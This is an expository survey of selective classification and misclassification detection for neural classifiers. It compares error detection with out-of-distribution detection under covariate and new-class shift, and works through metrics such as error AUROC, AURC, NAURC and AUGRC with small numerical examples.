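# Selective classification and misclassification detection: finding a classifier's errors with and without distribution shift

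## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain when it may be wrong?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An ordinary classifier answers every time, even when the photograph is badly blurred or shows something that no class on the list describes. Selective classification lets it abstain. The system computes a confidence score for each prediction, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. If the score passes a threshold, the system keeps the prediction. Otherwise, it sends the input to a person or a slower procedure. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a medical system that passes uncertain patients to doctors and diagnoses the rest itself. *Selective Classification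 for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the example of an autopilot that returns control to the driver.

Any system can avoid errors by refusing every input, so it matters which inputs it refuses. Misclassification detection, sometimes called failure prediction, is the study of how reliably a score ranks a classifier's correct predictions above its incorrect ones, without fixing a threshold for refusal.

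### From an input to a confidence score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, and most scores come from numbers that the network produces anyway on the way to a prediction. An image enters as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers transform it, and just before the end it has become a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers that serves as the network's internal representation of the image. The final layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With K classes there are K logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

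$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. That largest value is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline confidence score. It is a post-hoc score, meaning that it is computed from a trained classifier without changing the classifier.

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Raising the top logit from 4 to 5 raises that class's probability to 0.946. Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

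The exponential in the softmax easily produces high probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. On the real digits that it misread, the average was 86%. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. But a score for deciding when to abstain only has to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right, and it can do that even if all its values are too high.

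### Coverage and selective risk

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ maps an input $x$ to a class, and the accept rule $g$ compares the confidence score $s(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$:

$$g(x) = 1 \text{ if } s(x) \ge \tau, \quad \text{and } g(x) = 0 \text{ (abstain) otherwise.}$$

Two quantities describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

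$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the true class, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. On a finite test set, coverage is the fraction of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the fraction of accepted inputs that are misclassified. An operator can measure coverage without labels but needs them to measure selective risk. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use coverage to monitor for distribution shift, raising an alarm when coverage on incoming data departs from what the training distribution would produce.

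Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 93.54% of held-out images correctly. They used the MSP as the confidence score, chose thresholds on half of those images and measured the results on the other half. The table shows the trade-off, with their figures scaled to 10,000 images. The counts are approximate because the first row comes from all the held-out images and the others from one half.

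| Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 650 | 0 |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 560 | 130 |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 350 | 390 |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 230 | 620 |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 130 | 1,010 |
| 78.6% | 0.9% | 70 | 1,570 |

As the threshold rises, coverage and selective risk both fall, and the classifier gives up more correct answers for each further error it avoids. At the first increase, it refuses about 220 images, about 90 of them errors, so it loses roughly one and a half correct answers for each wrong one. At the last increase, it refuses about 610 more images to catch 50 or 60 errors, losing nine or ten correct answers for each.

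With a perfect score, which would rank every error below every correct prediction, the classifier would abstain on the 650 errors first and reach zero selective risk at 93.5% coverage. A score that carried no information would leave selective risk at 6.5% at any threshold. The MSP falls between these limits. At about 93.5% coverage, abstaining by MSP removes a little under half of the errors.

### When the data change

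Those figures apply if new images resemble the old ones. Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD inputs can differ from the training data in two main ways, which affect the classifier very differently.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then shown paintings of cats. The model may still classify many of the paintings correctly. Under new-class shift, also known as semantic shift or label shift, the inputs belong to classes absent from training. Every prediction is then wrong, because the classifier can only predict classes it was trained on.

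New classes can be close to the old ones or far from them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A picture of a meerkat is near-OOD, a new class within the same general subject. A picture of a house number is far-OOD. An ape of a breed missing from the training pictures is a case of covariate shift, since "ape" is still the right answer. Jaeger and colleagues also object to the word "near", because many covariate shifts are nearer to the training data than any new class.

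Liang and colleagues apply the same definitions of coverage and selective risk to shifted data by averaging over the inputs that arrive in use, whatever their source. If a tenth of the images reaching the CIFAR-10 classifier showed objects outside its ten classes, and it kept its usual accuracy on the rest, its error rate at full coverage would rise from 6.5% to about 15.8%. Even with a perfect confidence score, the classifier would then have to abstain on about one image in six to avoid every error.

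The same few test sets recur throughout this research:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists the ten classes of the first (airplane, cat, frog, truck and so on) and the hundred of the second, which fall into 20 broader groups.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes of objects and animals and 50,000 validation images, which researchers generally use as the test set.
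- ImageNet-C consists of those validation images after artificial damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. They made a CIFAR-10 version too.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that a common network, ResNet-50, got wrong. A different network then scored about 2% on them, against an estimated 90% for people.
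- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that ResNet-50's error rate was 63.9% on the renditions and 7.9% on ordinary images of the same classes.
- ImageNetV2 is a fresh test set of 10,000 photographs from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a project that repeated the original collection procedure as closely as it could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, though a later analysis put the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how the new images were chosen.
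- ImageNet-Sketch comes from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) and has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet holds 50,000 photographs that paid volunteers took at home, with background, rotation and viewpoint set at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, report that accuracy falls by 40 to 45 points on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.

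All the ImageNet variants in this list, and the shared part of ObjectNet, test covariate shift. Classifiers lose anywhere from a few points of accuracy, on ImageNetV2, to nearly all of it, on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A is an unusual test for a confidence score because its makers selected the images for being misclassified. To test new-class shift, researchers usually train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. A common near-OOD test runs a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images, and a far-OOD test runs the same classifier on photographs of house numbers.

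### From the reject option to the softmax baseline

The idea that a machine may decline to answer predates modern neural networks. Chow (1957) treated the automatic reading of printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rejection rule and a general relation between a system's error rate and its rejection rate.

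The rule is short. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost $\varepsilon$. If the true probability of class $k$ given the input is $p(k \mid x)$, the best available answer is wrong with probability $1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$, which is also its expected cost. The system should therefore answer only when

$$\max_k p(k \mid x) > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the classifier answers when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Thresholding the maximum softmax probability (MSP) applies the same rule but uses the network's softmax output in place of the true probability, which is unknown in practice.

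Chow's cost-based formulation also requires someone to set a penalty for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone could do this sensibly for an autopilot. The alternative is to fix the highest tolerable selective risk and maximise coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents both models.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, built a theory around that trade between risk and coverage. They adopted the name "selective classification" for what others had called classification with a reject option, and examined an idealised setting in which the labels contain no noise and some rule in a known family $F$ is exactly right. Their strategy is to answer only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. The true rule is among them, so the answers are never wrong. For a finite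 family and $m$ training examples, coverage is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no lower than

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\, O\!\left(|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

so the refused share shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. For infinite families the guarantee can collapse. Even with linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any learner that insists on zero risk has to refuse everything.

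Networks trained on photographs do not meet these assumptions, so work on deep learning took a more pragmatic approach. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a trained network and looked for a threshold on an existing score. They compared the MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and treats variation in the output as a sign of doubt. The two performed nearly identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the selective risk was 10% with the MSP and more than 20% with dropout. The MSP, which needs less computation, also often did better in later comparisons.

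A few months earlier, Hendrycks and Gimpel had used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to predict both whether a classifier will err on a given input and whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. On CIFAR-10, a random correct prediction had a higher MSP than a random incorrect one 93% of the time, a figure known as the error AUROC. On the harder CIFAR-100, it was 87%. A random CIFAR-10 image had a higher MSP than a random scene photograph from another dataset 95% of the time. The method also worked, with varying success, on film reviews, news stories and speech.

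### Four fields with one stated purpose

Researchers soon began to study the two problems separately. In 2017 *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* presented the MSP purely as a detector of OOD inputs and set out to improve it. Its method, ODIN, cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. Such progress was easy to measure because, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts, Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown that existing datasets could serve as OOD data. Creating a new benchmark therefore required little more than pairing two datasets.

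Jaeger and colleagues identify four lines of research meant to detect a classifier's failures in use: misclassification detection, selective classification, OOD detection, and predictive uncertainty quantification, which aims to assign meaningful probabilities to predictions. They attribute the separation mostly to history and to evaluation measures that became established around each line's own methods.

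Misclassification detection uses ranking metrics such as the error AUROC. These are hard to interpret when a method alters the classifier, because the altered classifier makes different mistakes and the method is then evaluated on those. A method could even improve its score by adding errors that are easy to detect. Work on uncertainty quantification favours metrics that combine how well predictions are ordered with how accurate the stated probabilities are, and these apply only to scores that are probabilities. OOD detection labels inputs by whether they are unusual, which need not match whether the classifier is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues consider the formulation of selective classification the closest to the purpose these fields share, but its experiments had used ID data almost exclusively.

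Liang and colleagues observe that selective classification dealt with errors on ID inputs, while OOD detection dealt with inputs from new classes. They also observe that research on covariate shift tried to make classifiers more accurate but paid little attention to abstaining on the inputs those classifiers still got wrong. Even papers that addressed both ID errors and new classes usually scored the two separately.

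Methods were isolated in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues point to three methods that train a network to produce its own confidence estimate: ConfidNet from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers from selective classification, and a method by DeVries and Taylor from OOD detection. The three are technically very similar, but nobody had compared them all until Jaeger and colleagues did.

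## Why is spotting an unfamiliar input not the same as spotting an error?

An OOD detector scores how familiar each input looks and refuses the unfamiliar ones. An error detector refuses the predictions that are most likely to be wrong. They often refuse the same inputs, because classifiers make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. But a classifier can get a familiar input wrong or an unfamiliar one right, and in those cases one detector should refuse the input and the other should accept it. The table shows what each would do if it worked perfectly.

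| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input (ID) | A photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". Both detectors accept it. | A photograph of a cat, labelled "dog". The OOD detector accepts it and the error detector refuses it. |
| Unfamiliar input (OOD) | A painting of a cat, labelled "cat". The OOD detector refuses it and the error detector accepts it. | A painting of a cat, labelled "dog", or a photograph of a meerkat, labelled "cat". Both detectors refuse it. |

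An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector and an error detector can disagree about many inputs. Suppose that ResNet-50 receives 1,000 renditions from ImageNet-R, where its error rate is 63.9%, and 1,000 ordinary images of the same classes, where it is 7.9%. A perfect OOD detector would refuse all the renditions, including 361 that the network classified correctly, and would accept 79 errors among the ordinary images. Its coverage would be 50% and its selective risk 7.9%. A perfect error detector would accept all 1,282 correctly classified images and no others, for a coverage of 64.1% and a selective risk of 0%.

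### Outliers and wrong predictions

The imaginary ape-and-bear classifier of Jaeger and colleagues shows a more basic problem, which is that the data alone can't always determine whether an input is an outlier. The meerkat and the house number are clearly outliers, since neither "ape" nor "bear" is a correct answer. But the ape from a breed missing in training is an outlier if the training distribution means the particular breeds in the training set, and an inlier if it means apes in general. A blurred photograph of a familiar breed raises the same difficulty, because blur comes in degrees and someone has to choose the cut-off.

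Whether a prediction is wrong does not depend on such a choice. Jaeger and colleagues give each input a failure label, which is the same as the loss $\ell$ in the selective risk. The prediction is a success if the classifier calls the unfamiliar ape an ape, and a failure if it calls it a bear. The failure label depends on the classifier as well as the input, so a better classifier turns some failures into successes, while the outlier label stays the same.

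The definition works for every kind of input:

- On ID inputs, a failure is an ordinary misclassification. The image may not show enough to identify the class, or the model may fit the data poorly. Liang and colleagues call these Type A errors.
- Under covariate shift, a prediction fails only if it names a class other than the true one. Besides blur and noise, this covers medical images from another hospital's scanner, satellite images from another season and new breeds of a known animal. Liang and colleagues call these Type C errors.
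- Under new-class shift, every prediction is a failure. These are Type B errors.

### Three pitfalls in testing

Tests of a method meant to catch a classifier's failures should score the method on whether it identifies the classifier's wrong predictions. Jaeger and colleagues describe three ways tests fall short of this.

The first pitfall is that each field has its own metrics. One of these, the error AUROC, can favour a method that makes its classifier worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore ask for a single metric that applies to any score and accounts for the classifier's accuracy.

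The second is that tests cover few of the ways in which classifiers fail. In particular, none of the fields covers covariate shift, in which familiar classes change in appearance. Jaeger and colleagues think it unrealistic, for most applications, to expect failures from new classes but none from such changes.

The third pitfall is that most OOD detection papers state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but test how well a method predicts the outlier label. Jaeger and colleagues accept that label for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier. When there is one, scoring against the outlier label rewards a detector for accepting ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

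Many OOD detectors do worse at OOD detection because they give low scores to ID errors too. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, tested four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The detectors were far worse at telling OOD images from misclassified ID images than from correctly classified ones. The researchers set each threshold to accept 95% of the ID images and measured the share of OOD images that was also accepted. Across the detectors, that share ranged from 11.02% to 36.88% when the ID images were all correctly classified, and from 38.78% to 85.23% when they were all misclassified.

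Part of the reason may be that OOD images and ID errors have similar feature vectors. LeVine and colleagues took OOD photographs of scenes and found the CIFAR-10 test image closest to each in feature space. The classifier was right on 76.42% of these neighbours, compared with 91.89% of all the test images. Their detector, AbeT, learns to lower the network's confidence on inputs the network misclassifies. They suggest that this also lowers confidence on nearby OOD inputs, but they offer this as intuition, not proof.

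An error detector should refuse both misclassified ID images and OOD images, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. The usual OOD test penalises a detector for confusing them, and it uses a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. A classifier with 91.89% accuracy misclassifies about 8.1% of ID images, but this threshold refuses only 5%. At least 3.1% of ID images are therefore errors that the detector accepts, however good its ranking.

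Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving ID errors out of tests on new classes. Counting them as failures would shift the test's focus away from new classes, and counting them as successes would reward scores that give errors high confidence. The test then compares correct ID predictions with new-class inputs, as in LeVine and colleagues' lower range of figures. It doesn't measure how well a score finds ID errors, which needs a separate test.

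### Using an OOD detector to decide when to abstain

Liang and colleagues take the operator's point of view and measure coverage and selective risk on whatever mixture of inputs arrives in use, an approach they call generalised selective classification. All three types of error count equally in the selective risk.

A perfect OOD detector, used as the accept rule, would accept exactly the ID inputs, so the selective risk would equal the classifier's usual error rate. For EVA, a network with 88.76% accuracy on ImageNet, that would be about 11%. The detector cannot lower this rate because an ID input can still be misclassified. Researchers who study OOD detection also tend to use "OOD" only for inputs from new classes. A perfect detector in that narrower sense would also accept inputs under covariate shift, including those the classifier gets wrong.

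A real out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives overlapping scores to in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs, so a threshold strict enough to refuse most OOD inputs also refuses some ID ones. The classifier labels many of these ID inputs correctly, and refusing them reduces coverage and can raise the error rate among the remaining predictions.

Liang and colleagues showed this by mixing ImageNet's validation images with images of new classes and comparing two scores on EVA. One was the gap between the two largest logits, which they propose as a confidence score. The other was ViM, an OOD detector that measures how far a feature vector departs from the main directions in which ID features vary. ViM had a much higher OOD AUROC, with a random ID image scoring higher than a random new-class image 94.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the logit gap. But ViM was worse at separating right from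 wrong predictions on the ID images. As the threshold rose, selective risk increased when they used ViM and fell when they used the logit gap.

This matters less when new classes cause most of the errors, because an OOD score can then be a decent error detector. EVA gets about 5,600 of the 50,000 validation images wrong, so there were many ID errors for the logit gap to detect. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues added 17,256 new-class images from a different collection, about a quarter of the total. An OOD score based on distance to the nearest neighbours then did slightly better than the logit gap, with a selective risk of 10.8% against 11.7%, averaged over all coverages. On the validation images alone, it was clearly worse, at 4.6% against 2.4%.

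### Distance, uncertainty and novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, dispute an assumption behind the arguments so far, that OOD detectors at least detect OOD inputs. They argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart, so it may never learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. Feature-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its classes to choose, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

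Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached about 95% accuracy. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and when they gave it images of dogs, the feature vectors of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class centre, after allowing for the usual spread of the features. It gave an OOD AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

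Networks trained on all of ImageNet have richer features but the same weakness. For several of these networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD feature vectors. They gave it examples of both, which a real detector would not have, but it still could not fully separate them on the harder datasets. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better, though no detector can separate inputs whose features are identical.

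Even where the features differ, a detector still has to pick out the differences that matter. Keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for detecting a given OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But those directions did not transfer to other datasets. In one network, the 32 directions that helped most with one set of new classes made it harder to detect both textures and the plants and animals in a nature database.

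A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), for two reasons. First, some in-distribution (ID) inputs are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Classifiers were more uncertain about these than about other ID images, and logit-based scores separated them from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Second, classifiers can be confident on OOD inputs. Photographs of striped textures got scores similar to those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

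Low confidence on an in-distribution (ID) input is a fault when the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not when the goal is to detect errors. A classifier that is unsure about a photograph with several objects in it has good reason to abstain, even though the photograph is ID. High confidence on striped textures, or on dogs that look like cats to the network, is bad for both purposes, because the prediction is wrong and the score does not reveal it.

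An experiment with text shows that whether a detector has failed can depend on whether it is meant to find unfamiliar inputs or errors. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on that dataset. They then used sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as OOD inputs, and detectors based on uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of them. That is a very poor result for OOD detection, but BART may have classified many of the pairs correctly, because SNLI has the same task and the same three answers. Without BART's accuracy on SNLI, we can't tell whether accepting them was a mistake.

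Li and colleagues also consider several remedies, one of which is to measure how much a classifier's predictions would vary across the parameter settings that fit its training data. More ID data reduces this variation, and unlimited data would eliminate it, even though OOD inputs would still exist. In a small experiment, OOD detection did get worse as the training set grew.

Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. In one experiment, the ordinary classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as out-of-distribution (OOD), but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class.

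Modeling the training distribution and refusing low-probability inputs is also not enough to separate in-distribution (ID) inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Suppose that ID inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model that fits the ID data best has mean 0. It gives low probability to −3 as well as to 3, although −3 almost certainly came from the ID data. A model with its mean far to the left fits much worse but detects better, because it gives lower probability to larger numbers, and OOD inputs tend to be larger. Detection depends on the ratio between an input's probabilities under the two distributions, which cannot be estimated from ID data alone.

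### The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs

Novelty can still signal an error. On inputs from new classes no answer can be right, so detecting the shift and detecting the error are the same task. This holds only if the classes really are new. SUN, a collection of scene photographs often used as OOD data, shares some categories with ImageNet, and LeVine and colleagues used only 50 classes that do not overlap. Such overlap might explain why Liang and colleagues write in an appendix that classifiers sometimes get inputs from new classes right, even though their own definition of a Type B error rules that out.

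A correct answer on a strange input may also be luck. If apes and bears are equally common, the ape-and-bear classifier will be right about half the time on pictures too blurred to make out, and each lucky guess counts as a success under the failure label. Over many inputs this does little harm, because a good confidence score should rank predictions with a 50% chance of being right near the bottom. A more serious worry is that success on one kind of shifted input is weak evidence of success on another. LeVine and colleagues point out that confidence scores which match a model's accuracy on held-out ID data can become badly misleading far from the training data, so they want users to know when an input is unfamiliar.

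Some users also need to know why the system refused an input. Someone can retake a blurred photograph, whereas an animal missing from the class list may call for a new class. A single error score does not distinguish these two cases, and some systems keep separate scores for errors and OOD inputs. Sometimes the goal is to find the unfamiliar objects themselves. LeVine and colleagues also apply their method to street scenes, to pick out the pixels of objects such as tyres, boxes or cows on the road.

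### Whether to accept a correct answer on a shifted input

The two sides disagree about covariate shift. Both would reject inputs from new classes, and someone using an OOD detector can also screen ID inputs for errors. A designer has to decide whether the system should accept a painting of a cat that the classifier correctly labels "cat".

Jaeger et al. and Liang et al. would accept it. Li et al. also think that many applications are better served by a classifier that copes with mild covariate shift, such as noisy photographs or images from a different hospital, than by one that only flags it. They note that designers build networks to give the same answer despite such changes, so using a network's output to detect the changes works against the design.

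Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be maximally uncertain on a separate set of OOD images. On CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on ID images and reduced it by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images. An evaluation based on outlier labels would not show this loss of accuracy.

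A stricter policy can still make sense, for instance if a hospital has validated a diagnostic system for one type of scanner and does not want it used on images from any other. Accepting a shifted image is then a failure even if the diagnosis is right, whereas under the ordinary failure label it is a success and refusing the image would discard a correct diagnosis. In the ImageNet-R example, a perfect system would answer on 64% of images if it accepted every correct prediction, but on only 46% if the images also had to be familiar. The stricter policy also brings back the problem of the unfamiliar ape, because someone has to decide how large a change makes an input unfamiliar.

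## How is the separation of correct from incorrect predictions measured?

Researchers usually reduce a confidence score's performance to one number so that they can compare methods. The metrics differ in whether they measure the classifier's accuracy as well as how the score ranks predictions, and in how heavily they penalize an error at each place in the ranking. Either difference can change which method scores best.

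Five predictions are enough to work through all the common metrics. Suppose a classifier's predictions, ordered from most to least confident, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Its error rate is 40%. A perfect confidence score would rank both errors last.

### Metrics that depend only on the ranking

The error AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct one has the higher score. If $C$ is the set of correct predictions and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

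$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j],$$

with a tie counting as half. The example has six such pairs. Only one is in the wrong order, because the error in third place ranks above the correct prediction in fourth. The error AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.833. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect score gives 1.

The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate looks at a single threshold. Let $\tau_{95}$ be the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of the correct predictions. The metric is the share of errors that pass it too:

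$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W} \mathbf{1}[s_j \ge \tau_{95}]$$

In the example, the threshold has to accept all three correct predictions, so it also accepts the error in third place. That is one of the two errors, so the rate is 0.5. A lower rate is better. OOD tests use the same metric with ID and OOD inputs in place of correct and incorrect predictions, so readers have to check which version a paper means. The rate can be high even for a useful score. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 classifier still accepts roughly half of its errors at a threshold that keeps 95% of its correct predictions.

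### Metrics that average over coverage

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also depends on how many errors the classifier makes. It is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. With $\ell_i$ equal to 1 if the $i$-th most confident prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i\right).$$

The term in brackets is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions. The table lists it for the example, along with two other quantities that later metrics use.

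| Predictions accepted | Last one accepted | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect score | Accepted errors as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 4 | correct | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.130 | 0.160 |

The AURC is 0.197 when computed with prefix averages, which give equal weight to the selective risk after each prediction. Jaeger and colleagues instead join the points of the curve with straight lines and measure the area underneath, which gives 0.157. The two methods nearly agree with thousands of test images, but the handling of ties can still affect the result. Jaeger and colleagues found one earlier program that put tied predictions in an arbitrary order. In another, the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that the score could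 reach, which favoured scores that give many predictions the same highest value.

Random scores have an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, on average. A perfect score does not reach zero either, because at high coverage it has to accept some errors. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, subtracts this unavoidable part to obtain the excess AURC:

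$$\text{e-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*, \qquad \text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Here $r$ is the error rate and $\text{AURC}^*$ is the AURC of a perfect score, often called the oracle. The approximation holds for large test sets. In the example, the exact value of $\text{AURC}^*$ is 0.130, so the e-AURC is 0.067.

The subtraction was meant to leave only the quality of the ranking, but the result still depends on the error rate. Random scores have an e-AURC of about 0.049 when 5% of predictions are wrong and about 0.179 when 20% are. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide by the e-AURC of random scores and call the result the normalised AURC:

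$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{r - \text{AURC}^*}$$

A perfect score gets 0, random scores get 1 on average, and anything above 1 is worse than random. The example gives 0.067/0.270, or 0.247.

The last metric in common use comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, accepted or not, and call this the generalised risk. Its average is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve:

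$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i\right)$$

The example gives 0.160. Averaged over the thresholds, 16% of all inputs end in an error that the system accepts.

### When a worse classifier gets a better number

Suppose retraining the classifier makes the fourth prediction wrong but leaves every confidence score unchanged. The list is now correct, correct, wrong, wrong, wrong. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, but the error AUROC rises from 0.833 to a perfect 1 because no error now ranks above a correct prediction. The false-positive rate, e-AURC and NAURC all fall to 0, their best value. Apart from accuracy, only AURC and AUGRC get worse, rising to 0.287 and 0.240.

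This matters for methods that change the classifier, either through training or by averaging several runs. ConfidNet's learned score originally beat Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by error AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result but found that dropout had also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the lower, and therefore better, AURC on both datasets, with 0.00523 against 0.00532 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100. They also describe a variant of the ranking metric average precision that treats errors as the class to find. Its values are typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier gets most predictions wrong.

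Conversely, a good AURC may mostly reflect the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues compared a convolutional network that was 73.3% accurate with a vision transformer that was 91.6% accurate. With the MSP used for both, the AURC fell from 0.077 for the convolutional network to 0.014 for the transformer. By the formulas above, the NAURC fell only from about 0.17 to 0.13, so most of the improvement in AURC came from the transformer making fewer errors.

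If the classifier and test set are fixed, AURC, e-AURC and NAURC rank any set of scores in the same order, since they differ only by constants. Studies of post-hoc scores can therefore use whichever of the three is most convenient.

### The weight of the most confident errors

AURC has another peculiarity, which remains when the classifier is fixed. An error accepted early stays in the selective risk at every higher coverage, and at low coverage it is divided by a very small number of accepted predictions. An error at rank $t$ adds

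$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k} \ \text{ to AURC}, \qquad \frac{n-t+1}{n^2} \ \text{ to AUGRC}.$$

In a ranking of 10,000 predictions from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

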